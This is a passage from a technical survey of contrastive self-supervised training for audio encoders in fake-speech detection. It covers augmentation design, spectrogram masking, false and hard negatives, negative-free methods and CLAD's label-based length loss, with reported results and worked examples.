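| Room responses of up to 1 second, instead of 75 milliseconds | 77.9% | 49.3% |
| Reverberation from the preceding second of music | 80.1% | 50.6% |
| Frequencies down to 160 Hz, instead of 300 Hz | 80.5% | 54.5% |

The second change concerns negatives and the last concerns the encoder's input. The other three make the positive pairs more realistic, and together they added 5.6 percentage points on artificial degradation and 10.9 on real recordings. A response cut off at 75 milliseconds contains only the earliest reflections, so the original encoder was never trained on the long tail of sound in a large hall, or on reverberation left over from music played before the segment began. CLAD's echo is a single delayed copy, a much cruder imitation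 of a room than either version, so robustness to it may not carry over to speech recorded in a real room.

Adding more altered copies of each recording did not reliably help. With 512 recordings per batch and an InfoNCE-type loss, a second altered copy lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 76.9% on artificially degraded audio and from 58.2% to 46.0% on real recordings. With a triplet loss, which only requires a recording to be closer to its matching copy than to a non-matching one by some margin, the second copy made little difference.

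### Hiding parts of the spectrogram

Wu and colleagues exclude masking, which blanks out stretches of time or bands of frequency, for the same reason they exclude pitch shifting. That is reasonable for a list of likely attacks, but masking can still be useful in training, where nobody has to listen to the result. If each copy is missing part of the audio, the encoder has to match the copies using what remains and can't rely on a single detail.

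In *AudioMosaic*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) build their pairs mainly this way. They make two slightly different copies of a recording, convert them to spectrograms and divide each spectrogram into small patches. They then remove stretches of time from one copy and frequency bands from the other, and give the encoder only the remaining patches.

The pattern of the mask matters as well as its size. Neighbouring patches of a spectrogram are very similar, so removing patches at random still leaves the two copies with a lot of local detail in common. Random masks work well in Audio-MAE, an earlier system that learns by using neighbouring patches to fill in missing ones, but they make the match too easy in contrastive training. Huang and colleagues found that random masks and frequency-only masks did noticeably worse than masks along both time and frequency, while time-only masks were competitive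 at low masking ratios. Their best setting removed 60% along time and 40% along frequency. They suggest that sound is more repetitive over time than across frequencies, where a heavy mask can remove cues such as pitch and timbre.

An encoder trained this way keeps evidence that audio is fake, at least for some kinds of fake audio. Huang and colleagues added a linear classifier, fine-tuned the whole network to detect synthetic environmental sounds, and tested it on fakes made from text descriptions. When the source recordings and generators were both new, the equal error rate was 4.8%, compared with 17.2% for BEATs, another pretrained encoder, combined with AASIST. However, these were everyday sounds, and speech generators may leave different traces.

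### Setting strength, frequency of use and order

The two clips in each positive pair should differ as much as the recordings the detector will process, while keeping the evidence required for detection. The designer has to decide how strong to make each manipulation, how often to apply it, and in what order.

Suppose the program applies a fade to each copy independently with probability p. A pair then contains one faded and one unfaded copy in 2p(1 − p) of cases, which is 18% for p = 0.1 and reaches its maximum of 50% at p = 0.5. At p = 1, both copies are always faded. The encoder still learns to treat two different fades as equivalent, but it is never trained on an unfaded recording, even though most recordings are unfaded.

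If the program applies each of CLAD's eight manipulations independently with probability 0.5, a copy undergoes four on average, and only one pair in 65,536 consists of two untouched copies. With probability 0.1, about 19% of pairs are untouched, and the encoder learns nothing about invariance from them because the two copies are identical. A designer can avoid both extremes by first drawing the number of manipulations and then choosing which ones to apply.

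The order of manipulations matters because most of them don't commute. Noise added before a fade gets quieter along with the speech, while noise added afterwards stays constant as the speech fades. Chang and colleagues add noise before the room and microphone responses, so that the noise also sounds as if it were in the room. They alter only one member of each pair because their database always stores clean music. CLAD alters both, which suits a detector that has no clean original to compare with.

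A transformation must also differ between the two copies in a pair to produce invariance. Step 4 above hides the same parts of the spectrogram in both copies. This forces the encoder to use the rest of the spectrogram, but does not directly train it to match a masked recording to an unmasked one.

When pairs are too easy, the loss quickly approaches zero and lookup accuracy is near 100%. The batch-normalisation leak has the same symptoms, but making the manipulations stronger helps to tell the two apart. Accuracy should drop if the pairs were merely too easy, and stay high if the encoder was relying on batch statistics.

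Huang and colleagues also measure how many dimensions the representations use. They arrange a batch of representations in a matrix, compute its singular values (the spread along each independent direction) and divide each by their sum to get shares pₖ. The effective rank is exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ). Four equal shares give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. Masks along time and frequency led to a higher effective rank than random masks at the same masking ratios. Huang and colleagues treat a very low effective rank as a warning sign, but don't take a high one as proof that the encoder is good.

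If the pairs are too hard, the loss stays high, as it does in collapse, but the vectors still vary between recordings. To find the manipulation responsible, the designer can apply one manipulation at a time to held-out recordings and measure how similar the resulting vectors are to those of the clean versions. If the similarity stays low for one manipulation while rising for the others, that manipulation is probably too strong.

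### What the encoder keeps and what it discards

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, worked out what an ideal encoder would learn from such pairs. They assume that a hidden set of variables generates each input. Some of these, the content c, are always the same in both copies. The rest, the style s, may change. The original is f(c, s) and its altered copy x̃ is f(c, s̃), where f is the process that turns the variables into an image or a recording.

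They proved that an encoder g recovers the content if it minimises

average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term is the squared distance between the representations of the two copies, so it increases if the encoder's output depends on any style that the augmentation changes. H is the entropy of the representations. It is highest when they spread evenly over the available space, which rewards the encoder for keeping as much information as it can. The best solution therefore contains all of the content and nothing else. With many negatives, InfoNCE approaches this combination of alignment and uniformity.

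The theorem needs strong assumptions. The process f must be smooth and reversible, so that different variables never produce the same recording. Every style variable must have some chance of changing. The representation must have exactly as many dimensions as the content, and the amount of data must be unlimited. Loud noise and lossy compression violate reversibility because they can make two different recordings nearly or exactly the same.

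In this theory, "content" means whatever the augmentations leave unchanged, whether or not it matters for the task. Suppose a speech generator adds a faint hiss and makes the intonation too flat. If the positive pairs contain random amounts of added noise, the level of hiss differs between copies and counts as style, so the ideal encoder discards it but keeps the flat intonation, which the noise doesn't affect. If the hiss were the generator's only flaw, the encoder would discard the only evidence of forgery, even though adding noise doesn't turn a fake recording into a real one.

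The representation loses less style information when style and content are related. von Kügelgen and colleagues simulated data with five content and five style variables, and tried to predict both from the representation. R², the share of the variation that the prediction explains, was 0.98 or higher for content in every setting. For style, it was 0.07 when the variables were independent, but 0.80 when style partly depended on content. So a detector may still be able to infer a disrupted trace if it usually accompanies one that the augmentations leave intact.

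In practice, the encoder can also lose information that the augmentations did not change. In another experiment, von Kügelgen and colleagues trained encoders on computer-generated images of seven kinds of object in coloured surroundings.

| Difference between copies | Kind of object (accuracy) | Background colour (R²) | Object position (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours distorted | 42% | 0.01 | 0.61 |
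| Small crops | 14% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Both | 100% | 0.02 | 0.69 |

With small crops alone, the classifier was right 14% of the time, which is chance for seven kinds. Adding colour distortion to the same crops raised accuracy to 100%, so the crops had not destroyed the information. The encoder had probably been matching two crops of one image by their shared background colour, without learning much about the shapes. Changing the colours removed this shortcut. The position column fits this explanation less well, because the classifier could again recover position in the combined case, even though crops change it.

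An audio encoder could match positive pairs by a steady hum or a particular microphone, much as an image encoder could match them by background colour. Two manipulated copies of a recording usually share the same microphone, words and speaker, and any of these may be enough to distinguish the recording from thousands of others. The contrastive loss alone therefore does not guarantee that the encoder keeps traces of synthesis, even when every manipulation leaves them intact.

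Discarding information can also help. Varying the volume makes the encoder less likely to rely on incidental loudness differences between real and fake recordings, and shifting or cropping in time does the same for the silences at the beginning and end.

Time stretching is harder to judge. It analyses the sound in short windows, changes their spacing and rebuilds the waveform, which leaves audible artefacts. All four existing detectors that Wu and colleagues tested let through fewer fakes after stretching. AASIST's false acceptance rate fell from 0.83% to 0.03% at a factor of 0.9. Wu and colleagues suggest that stretching leaves artefacts that are also common in synthetic speech. If so, stretching a real recording adds them too, and an encoder trained to match the stretched and unstretched versions learns to ignore them, including in fakes. We can't tell from the experiment how serious this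 is, because they manipulated only the fakes and did not measure how many stretched real recordings the detectors would have rejected. Codecs pose the same problem more severely, since the traces they leave can themselves be evidence of forgery.

Xu and colleagues see this as a general difficulty in audio. Speaker traits, intonation, recording conditions and meaning are so tightly mixed in the signal that it is often hard to decide which to suppress.

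### Keeping track of the transformation

An encoder f can also represent a manipulation t in a predictable way instead of ignoring it. This property, called equivariance, means that f(t(x)) ≈ Tₜ(f(x)), where Tₜ is a known or learned change to the representation. Invariance is the special case in which Tₜ changes nothing.

Suppose the representation has two entries. The first tracks volume and drops by 1 when the volume halves, while the second measures some trace of synthesis. Halving the volume then moves a recording from (3, 2) to (2, 2). A classifier with weights (0, 1) gives a score of 2 both times, so the detector is invariant even though the encoder is not. With weights (1, 1), the score would fall from 5 to 4. The classifier's weights therefore determine what the detector ignores, and training on recordings labelled real or fake may produce the wrong weights.

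Lee, Martínez-Ramírez and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Representation Learning for Audio Transformations*, trained encoders to represent audio processing such as equalisation, distortion and reverberation. Their positive pairs consist of two different pieces of music that have gone through the same processing, and the negatives include the same piece with different processing. This reverses the usual approach, used in CLAD, of pairing versions of the same recording that have been manipulated differently.

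Their system produces one vector for the processed audio and another, derived from it, for the processing alone. They compared three training objectives:

- **Processing consistency** uses the reversed pairs to bring together the processing vectors of different recordings with the same effect.
- **Description alignment** matches the processing vector to an encoding of the actual effects and their settings.
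- **Forward prediction** starts from the representation of the unprocessed audio and the processing information, and predicts the representation of the processed audio. This is the equivariance objective.

In a test of the processing vector, the system had to pick which of 20 candidates had the same effect as a processed recording. Average accuracy was 45.9% with forward prediction alone, 58.2% with processing consistency alone and 59.7% with description alignment alone. The best combination, processing consistency with description alignment, reached 61.1%. Forward prediction was more useful for identifying the effects in a chain from the vector for the processed audio. With all three objectives, the system named exactly the right set of effect types for 18.1% of recordings, compared with 17.3% without forward prediction.

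Ordinary audio encoders did very badly when the correct candidate was a different instrument and every wrong candidate used the query's own recording. CLAP, a general-purpose encoder, chose correctly 1.0% of the time, below the 5% expected from guessing, because it ranked candidates from the query's recording higher. Processing consistency reached 48.8%, but a classifier could still use the processing vector to identify the source as drums, bass, vocals or something else 67.2% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Some of this information about the source is unavoidable, because a compressor, which reduces differences in loudness, changes drums differently from a voice, so its effect can't be separated completely from the sound.

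Lee and colleagues also tested the best combination on new recordings and on effects from software not used in training. On new recordings, it scored 58.1% with the training effects and 61.1% with the new software's effects. On recordings it had seen in training, it scored 78.4% and 83.2% respectively. New implementations of familiar kinds of processing did not lower the score, but new recordings lowered it by about 20 percentage points. If the same holds for speech, which they did not test, a more varied collection of recordings would help more than further versions of the same manipulations.

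## Choosing negatives, or doing without them

By default, contrastive training treats all other recordings as negatives. This requires no labels, but it pushes a real recording away from other real recordings just as it does from fakes. The encoder learns to tell recordings apart, which it can do using only the words and the voice, without representing any trace of a speech generator.

An encoder that was perfect for detection would score badly on this task. Suppose it mapped every real recording to one point on the sphere and every fake to the opposite point, whatever the manipulation. A linear classifier could then separate real from fake without error. But the matching key would be identical to hundreds or thousands of other keys from the same class, so with CLAD's temperature and queue of 6,144 keys, the average InfoNCE loss would be about 8.40, hardly better than the 8.72 of a collapsed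 encoder.

### False negatives in CLAD's queue

In contrastive learning, a false negative is a negative that belongs to the same class as the query, not a fake that a detector misses. Whether a negative is false depends on the task. If the query is a real recording of one person, a real recording of another person is a false negative for a fake-speech detector but a true negative for a speaker-recognition system.

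CLAD trains on 25,380 recordings, of which 2,580 are real. If its queue of 6,144 recordings is a random sample of these, it holds about 625 real recordings (6,144 × 2,580 / 25,380) and 5,519 fakes. Training therefore pushes each real query away from about 625 other real recordings.

False negatives are much rarer in the tasks researchers developed these methods for. In *Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition*, Lepage and Dehak (2026) trained MoCo and many competing methods on about 1.1 million recordings of 5,994 celebrities, without using their names.

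| Training | Negatives per query | From the query's own class | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo on ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 65,536 | about 66 | 0.1% |
| MoCo on 5,994 speakers | 32,768 | about 5 | 0.017% |
| CLAD, real query | 6,144 | about 625 | 10% |
| CLAD, fake query | 6,144 | about 5,519 | 90% |

Even the 10% for real queries understates the problem, because InfoNCE pushes a query hardest away from the most similar negatives. Suppose the encoder has begun to group real speech, so that a real query has similarity 0.3 to other real recordings and 0.1 to fakes. At a temperature of 0.07, each real negative then counts as much as 17 fakes, and the 625 real ones account for about two-thirds of the total push. The loss therefore opposes this grouping more strongly as the grouping improves.

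Wu and colleagues observed that contrastive training alone left the representations scattered. Without its label-based length loss, CLAD had an equal error rate of 4.36% on unmanipulated audio, compared with 3.02% for the same network trained conventionally on manipulated recordings. The full system reached 1.11%. False negatives are a likely cause of the scatter, but the experiment did not test this separately.

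MoCo's queue of 65,536 entries would hold the whole training set 2.6 times over. Each query would then have two or three older copies of the same recording among its negatives, with different manipulations. If these copies were as similar to the query as its positive is, the probability assigned to the positive could not exceed about 28%, and training would push apart versions of the same recording that it is supposed to pull together. Wu and colleagues shortened the queue to 6,144 for this reason. At that length, if each epoch goes through the recordings once in a new random order, only about 3% of queries have an older copy of the same recording among their negatives.

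More data would prevent repeats but not false negatives. ASVspoof 5, a later collection in the same series, has 18,797 real and 163,560 fake training recordings, according to *Spooftral* (2026). A queue of 65,536 would hold only about a third of these recordings, but about 10% of the queue would still be real.

Shortening the queue probably didn't hurt CLAD much. In speaker verification, which decides whether two recordings come from the same person, Lepage and Dehak measured an equal error rate of 9.35% with 256 negatives, 8.92% with 16,384, 8.49% with 32,768 and 8.71% with 65,536. Using the speakers' names to remove all false negatives lowered the best error rate only from 8.49% to 7.92%, but each query had only about five to remove.

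### Which recordings make useful negatives

Representing a feature does not lower the contrastive loss if the query shares that feature with all its negatives. Suppose that sharing a feature, such as the speaker, adds c to the similarity between two recordings, and that the positive always shares it with the query. If no negative does, the feature multiplies the positive's term in the loss by exp(c/τ), which is about 17 for c = 0.2 and a temperature τ of 0.07. If every negative shares it too, the same factor multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator, so it cancels.

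Negatives from the same clip share its voice, its microphone and any trace that a generator leaves from beginning to end, so the encoder cannot use these constant features to tell the negatives from the positive. It has to rely on what changes from moment to moment, which is mostly the words, whereas a detector needs the constant features. Same-clip negatives can also harm systems that need fine distinctions. In the original music-identification system that Araz and colleagues rebuilt, 18% of batches contained two segments of the same song, which the loss treated as negatives. Allowing only one segment per song produced one of the largest gains in their series of improvements.

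Negatives from the same speaker suit a detector better, because the encoder cannot separate them by voice but can still use the traces left by the generator. CLAD's queue already contains many of them. *SASV 2022* (2022), which describes a competition on verifying speakers in the presence of fakes, lists 20 speakers for the 25,380 training recordings. That is about 1,270 recordings per speaker, of which roughly 300 would be in the queue. A designer could raise this number by filling each batch with real and fake recordings of one person. The argument for doing so is based on the arithmetic of the loss, not on an experiment with fake speech.

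Shin and Lee (2026), in *Quantitative Analysis of Proxy Tasks for Anomalous Sound Detection*, trained encoders only on the sounds of machines in normal condition, so all the negatives in contrastive training came from one class. They then measured how often a faulty recording got a higher anomaly score than a normal one, where guessing gives 50%. When they scored recordings by their distance from normal sounds, SimCLR reached at most 57.6%, while encoders of the same family that had learned to identify individual machines reached 67.2%. Part of the difference may arise because identifying machines, unlike SimCLR, does not require pushing apart two recordings of the same machine, though the two kinds of training also differ in other ways.

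With labels, the simplest remedy is to skip every key that has the query's label. A real query would then keep its 5,519 fakes as negatives, and a fake query its 625 real recordings. The perfect detector described at the start of this section would now have a loss close to zero. However, the encoder would no longer need to distinguish recordings within a class, so it could also reach a loss close to zero by separating the training data by some incidental difference, such as the silence at the end of real recordings. This is also the main weakness of ordinary training. Supervised contrastive loss goes further and treats same-class recordings as positives.

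Without labels, a program can guess the classes by clustering. *Self-supervised Text-independent Speaker Verification using Prototypical Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2020) groups the representations and takes negative cluster centres only from other groups. This suits speaker recognition, where the clusters tend to correspond to voices. In fake-speech detection the clusters might also correspond to voices, and the method would then remove useful same-speaker negatives and leave most of the false negatives.

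### The risk in choosing hard negatives

Most negatives are so unlike the query that they teach the encoder little. In *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, Wu, Mosse and colleagues (2020) therefore keep only the harder ones. Their version of MoCo sorts the queue by similarity to the query and uses as negatives the keys between a lower and an upper percentile, which form a ring around the query. On four image datasets, this raised the accuracy of MoCo and two related methods by two to five percentage points.

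The upper limit excludes keys so close to the query that they may show the same thing. It also keeps the encoder from concentrating on fine detail, such as differences in fur between two cats, at the expense of broader categories. The lower limit has to rise gradually because the similarities mean little early in training. When the researchers selected hard negatives too aggressively at that stage, the encoder settled on a poor solution.

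In CLAD, this method would select false negatives. A ring from the 90th to the 99th percentile of similarity contains about 550 of the 6,144 keys. If the encoder has grouped real speech well, the 625 keys nearest to a real query are all real, including every key in the ring. The upper limit would exclude only the nearest 61. Hard-negative selection is therefore safe for a detector only after recordings of the same class as the query have been removed.

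The experiments on music support this order. Araz and colleagues first limited each batch to one segment per song, then compared InfoNCE-type training with a triplet loss that selects fairly hard negatives. With 768 songs per batch, the model trained with the triplet loss identified 63.4% of one-second queries in real recordings, compared with 58.7% for InfoNCE. Lowering the InfoNCE temperature from 0.05 to 0.02, which also puts more weight on hard negatives, raised its result to 61.8%. The decoupled loss, which omits the positive from the denominator as CLAD's printed formula does, did worse than the standard version, at 54.5%, so its advantage on images with few negatives did not carry over to this larger audio batch.

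Speaker labels can also prevent two recordings of one person from being treated as different people. *Clustering-based hard negative sampling for supervised contrastive speaker verification* (2025) trains with these labels and uses clustering to find hard negatives.

### When the recording channel gives the answer away

A recording's channel is the combination of microphone, room and transmission it has passed through. Speaker-recognition researchers usually make positive pairs from two segments of one recording, as COLA does. These segments share a channel and most negatives have a different one, so the encoder can match segments by the sound of the room instead of the voice.

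This shortcut can ruin the result. Huh, Heo and colleagues (2020), in *Augmentation adversarial training for self-supervised speaker recognition*, measured an equal error rate of 25.4% when they trained without augmentation. Their best system reached 8.65%. It combines added noise and simulated rooms with a second network that checks for leftover channel information:

1. The program cuts two segments, A and B, from one recording. It gives A one combination of noise and room, and B another.
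2. It makes an extra version of B with A's noise and room.
3. A classifier learns to tell from two representations whether their noise and room are the same.
4. The encoder learns to match A with B while making this classifier fail. The program does this by reversing the sign of the classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder.

The check reduced errors across the augmentations tested, but the augmentation probably accounts for most of the improvement. Lepage and Dehak reached 9.05% using SimCLR with the same type of encoder, noise and simulated rooms, but without such a classifier.

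Simulated channels are still a poor substitute for real ones. When Lepage and Dehak used the speakers' names to form positive pairs from different videos of the same person, SimCLR's error fell from 9.05% to 3.66% and MoCo's from 8.49% to 3.73%. These pairs differed in ways that added noise and reverberation had not reproduced.

Negatives with matched channels discourage the encoder from using the channel as a shortcut. The program gives some of the other recordings the same noise and room as the query, and gives the positive a different combination. The keys whose channel matches the query's are then all negatives, so an encoder that represents the channel has a higher loss. Matching channels is awkward with an ordinary queue because each key already has its own random manipulation. One solution is to draw the manipulations from a small fixed set, store the setting with each key, and select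 the keys whose setting matches the query's.

A detector faces a similar risk if its real recordings come from telephones and its fakes come directly from a computer, because the effects of the telephone line then separate the classes perfectly in training. Sending both kinds of recording through the same line removes this cue. Fakes with the same channel as a real query then become hard but correct negatives.

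### Training without negatives

Methods without negatives can't have false ones, but they need another way to prevent collapse. BYOL (short for "bootstrap your own latent") keeps MoCo's two encoders and drops the queue. The query encoder, here called the student, gets an extra small network, the predictor, which tries to predict the output of the slowly following encoder, the teacher, for the other copy of the recording. The loss is

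L = 2 − 2·cos(p, z′)

where p is the student's prediction and z′ the teacher's output. Huang and colleagues list BYOL-A, from 2021, as a version for general audio.

As in SimSiam, producing the same vector for every input would minimise this loss, but the asymmetry between the networks normally prevents training from reaching that solution. Only the student has a predictor, no gradient flows into the teacher, and the teacher changes too slowly for the two networks to converge quickly on a constant output. In Lepage and Dehak's version, the momentum rises from 0.996 to 1 during training, so the teacher stops changing by the end.

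The slow teacher seems to matter more for speech than for images. SimSiam has a predictor and blocks the gradient but uses the same weights on both sides. It worked well on ImageNet, but in the speaker tests its error was 28.9%, against 14.0% for BYOL. Lepage and Dehak attribute SimSiam's high error to collapse. SimSiam can still help when added to a contrastive loss. *Self-Supervised Speaker Verification with Simple Siamese Network and Self-Supervised Regularization* (2021) reached 7.0% error this way, though with a different encoder.

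VICReg prevents collapse explicitly by adding two penalties to the squared distance between copies. One is max(0, 1 − standard deviation), averaged over the entries of the vector. It is 1 for a collapsed encoder and 0 once every entry has a standard deviation of at least 1 across recordings. The other penalises correlation between entries, so that they don't all carry the same information. Without the correlation penalty, the speaker error rose from 11.3% to 27.2%. The best weights for the loss terms differed from those recommended for images.

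In DINO, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities over 65,536 artificial categories. The teacher receives only long segments of the recording, while the student also receives short ones. Subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs stops one category from dominating, and a low temperature stops the probabilities from becoming uniform. The model collapsed when Lepage and Dehak removed either safeguard.

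### How the two families compare

The table shows Lepage and Dehak's results with a small encoder. It lists computation relative to ordinary training with speaker labels, which had an error rate of 2.95%.

| Method | Protection against collapse | Computation | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Negatives from the batch | 2× | 9.05% |
| MoCo | Negatives from a queue | 4× | 8.49% |
| VICReg | Variance and correlation penalties | 2× | 11.33% |
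| BYOL | Predictor and slow teacher | 4× | 13.99% |
| SimSiam | Predictor and blocked gradient | 2× | 28.94% |
| DINO | Slow teacher and adjusted outputs | 12× | 6.04% |

DINO's lead over MoCo grew with a larger encoder, where DINO's error was 2.8% and MoCo's was 6.5%. The lead also held on recordings from other sources, including a collection of speech recorded in varied conditions, where DINO's error was 4.9% and MoCo's was 10.0%.

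However, DINO needed a great deal of tuning. Its error was 19.2% with the settings shared by the other methods, and Lepage and Dehak reduced it to 6.0% by changing the learning-rate schedule, augmentation, input resolution and optimiser, among other things. DINO also received six segments per recording, while the other methods received two two-second segments. With only two segments of that length, DINO's error was 14.5%, well above MoCo's. Its advantage therefore depends on how it uses many segments of different lengths, not only on the absence of negatives. MoCo was less sensitive to tuning. Its error stayed between 8.2% and 8.5% for momentum values from 0.99 to 0.999, although it rose to 24.4% at 0.9.

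Shin and Lee found a clearer advantage for negatives when they compared SimCLR and SimSiam directly on machine sounds. When both methods used encoders from the same family, a linear classifier tested on machines or conditions left out of its training, such as a different operating setting or recording device, reached at most 57.2% with SimCLR and 53.4% with SimSiam. With another family of encoders, SimSiam showed signs of collapse as the encoder grew. Copies of the same sound moved closer together, but so did different sounds, and uniformity worsened from −0.64 with the smallest encoder to −0.14 with the largest, where 0 means complete collapse.

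Memory use is a weaker argument against negatives than it may seem. *Label-Efficient Self-Supervised Speaker Verification With Information Maximization and Contrastive Learning* (2022) turns to methods like VICReg because negatives require large batches or stored representations. Large batches are a burden for SimCLR, and Huang and colleagues can use them partly because they remove most of each spectrogram before encoding it. Halving the number of patches cuts the computation for comparing them by three-quarters. But a queue of CLAD's size takes up only about 13 megabytes, even with 512 numbers per key. Running MoCo's second encoder is a larger burden than storing the queue, and BYOL and DINO need a second encoder too.

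Removing augmentation raised MoCo's speaker error from 8.5% to 20.3% and DINO's from 6.0% to 28.9%. The channel shortcut remains without negatives, since the positive pairs still share a channel, and the encoder may depend even more on well-chosen manipulations. MoCo did better without a projection head (8.5% against 12.5%), while VICReg and DINO did much worse. A detector that needs the head for training and then discards it may lose part of the invariance, as SimCLR did with noisy images.

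### A distance penalty with a classification loss

When labels are available, the classification task itself can prevent collapse. The total loss is then

L = L_class + λ·‖f(x) − f(t(x))‖²

where L_class measures how badly the detector separates real from fake. The second term is a consistency loss, which penalises any distance between a recording and its manipulated copy, and λ sets its weight. The method needs no queue, second encoder or large batch, only one more pass through the encoder for each recording.

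The consistency loss also keeps falling when two already similar copies move closer together, while InfoNCE barely changes. In the worked example from the section on momentum contrast, raising the similarity of two copies from 0.9 to 0.995 lowered InfoNCE by only about 0.05. The squared distance between them falls from 0.2 to 0.01, a drop almost four times as large.

A constant encoder has a consistency loss of zero, but a classifier can't use its output to tell real from fake. On ASVspoof 2019, the best such a classifier can do is give every recording a 10% probability of being real, for an average classification loss of 0.33. Suppose a useful encoder has a classification loss of 0.03 and an average squared distance of 0.2. If the consistency loss has weight λ, the total is 0.03 + 0.2λ, so collapse gives a lower total loss once λ exceeds 1.5. Weighting the two classes equally raises the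 constant encoder's loss to 0.69 and the limit on λ to 3.3. The vectors should have a fixed length, since the encoder could otherwise reduce the distance by shrinking all of them while the classifier increased its weights to compensate.

This combination allows the encoder to discard everything except what separates the training classes. The two-point encoder that did badly on InfoNCE is now ideal, with both losses near zero. If it separates the classes by a flaw that only the six training generators share, neither loss penalizes it for discarding other evidence. Negatives push the encoder to keep more information because it has to distinguish each recording from thousands of others, but the details it keeps may be words and voices instead of traces of synthesis.

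## Using labels to build the detector

An encoder that learns only to tell recordings apart may ignore everything that separates real speech from fake. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) analyses how this happens in a simplified linear model. Many encoders can minimise the contrastive loss, and gradient descent tends towards the one with the smallest weights. The paper proves that this encoder drops features relevant to the class if the representation has too few dimensions, or if the augmentations preserve irrelevant features better than relevant ones. The second condition probably holds for speech, since noise that leaves the words and the voice intact can still cover faint traces of synthesis.

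A classifier added afterwards can't recover what the encoder has dropped, so the labels need to influence the encoder itself. CLAD uses them to control the length of its vectors. Supervised contrastive training uses them to choose the positives, and joint training adds a classification loss.

### CLAD's length loss

Because cosine similarity divides each vector by its length, the contrastive loss leaves the length free, and Wu and colleagues use it to encode the label. Real recordings should get short vectors and fakes long ones:

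L_len = average of [ y·w·‖q‖ + (1 − y)·max(margin − ‖q‖, 0) ]

Here ‖q‖ is the length of the vector q, y is 1 for a real recording and 0 for a fake, the margin is 4 and the real-class weight w is 9. The encoder minimises the contrastive loss plus twice this length loss.

Suppose a real recording has the vector (0.3, 0.4) and a fake has (1.8, 2.4). They point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1 and the contrastive loss can't distinguish them. The real vector has length 0.5 and contributes 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. The fake has length 3, 1 short of the margin of 4, so it contributes 1. The average is 2.75, which adds 5.5 to the total loss. Lengthening the fake to 4 would remove its contribution, but the real vector contributes until its length is zero. The weight of 9 roughly balances the classes, because the training set has 8.8 fakes for every real recording.

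The program computes this loss on manipulated recordings, which discourages vectors from shrinking with the volume, as they did in the toy detector. If a fake's vector had length 5 at full volume and 2.5 at half volume, the quieter copy would add 1.5 to the loss. The loss does more to make vectors invariant for real recordings than for fakes. Two copies of a real recording with vectors of length 0.1 can be at most 0.2 apart, whatever their directions, but two copies of a fake with vectors of length 4 are 1.8 apart even when their cosine similarity is 0.9.

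However, a linear classifier can't always use length. It gives a vector at the origin the score b, and the scores of any two opposite vectors, z and −z, also average b. If the real recordings are near the origin and fakes surround them, any threshold that accepts the real ones also accepts some fakes. The contrastive loss makes this arrangement more likely because it spreads directions over the sphere. CLAD's low error shows that its linear layer finds a usable boundary, but Wu and colleagues don't state whether they keep the encoder fixed while training that layer. If they don't, the encoder could rearrange its vectors to suit the classifier. Giving the classifier the length as an extra input would avoid the problem.

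### Does real speech form one cluster?

The length loss assumes that real recordings resemble one another, while fakes vary because different algorithms produce them. This assumption is plausible for ASVspoof 2019, whose generators use very different methods. But all its real speech comes from studio recordings, so some of the similarity among real recordings may come from the recording conditions. Real speech from phones, meetings and online video is much more varied.

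Fakes may also have become more alike. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (Abdullah, Khan and Malik, 2026) describes speech generators that work like language models, predicting a sequence of codes that a neural codec's decoder turns into a waveform. Two such generators with the same decoder could leave similar traces. Real speech compressed with that codec also goes through the decoder, and Abdullah and colleagues found that detectors often mistake such recordings for fakes. With current generators, recordings might therefore cluster by codec as well as by whether they are real.

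*UniGADD* (2026) describes a deepfake detector meant to work for any generator. The detector almost reverses CLAD's assumption by dividing real samples into several clusters and giving each generator's fakes their own cluster. A direct test of that assumption for speech would use an encoder trained without the length loss to compare the average distance between real recordings with the average distance between fakes, across varied recordings and recent generators.

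The fakes used to compute the length loss all come from the six training generators, so even if the assumption holds, the formula does not guarantee a long vector for a fake from a new generator.

### Treating a whole class as positives

Supervised contrastive loss changes which recordings the encoder pulls together. For a query i, the positives P(i) are its own second copy and every other recording of the same class in the batch. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, define the loss as

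L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σₚ log [ exp(zᵢ·zₚ/τ) / Σₐ exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ]

where z is a normalised representation, |P(i)| is the number of positives, p runs over those positives, and a runs over everything in the batch except the query. The average over positives has to be outside the logarithm. With the average inside, a query can reach a fairly low loss by matching a few positives closely and neglecting the rest, and accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.7% to 67.4%.

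A batch of 24 recordings from ASVspoof 2019, with two copies of each, contains about 5 real and 43 fake items. A real query has 4 positives and 43 negatives, and a fake query has 42 positives and 5 negatives. Even with perfect separation, the loss doesn't reach zero, because the denominator for each positive includes all the other positives. It levels off near log 4 = 1.39 for real queries and log 42 = 3.74 for fake ones, so a high final loss here doesn't mean that training failed.

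This removes the false negatives that affect CLAD, but it also pulls together fakes from all generators. If training succeeds completely, every fake in the training set has the same vector, so the differences between generators are lost. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) calls this class collapse and warns that other tasks may need the lost variation. A detector might need it if a new generator appears and its owner wants to refit the classifier on a few new examples, because a collapsed encoder keeps little besides the old boundary between real and fake.

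In simulations, Xue and colleagues used data with two classes of two subclasses each. The subclasses would correspond to generators here. Early in training, after 45 epochs, all four groups were well separated, but the subclasses within each class later merged. They also proved that adding the ordinary contrastive loss, which still pushes apart recordings of the same class, can prevent this merging. The proof covers the linear model and the solution with the smallest weights.

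Grouping fakes by generator, as *UniGADD* does, also preserves the differences, but it may not help with new generators. In *DeepfakeGenome* (2026), a study of tracing deepfakes to the method that made them, contrastive training made known classes more compact. But the clusters for unseen methods became much less distinct, and overall uniformity worsened from −3.06 to −2.70.

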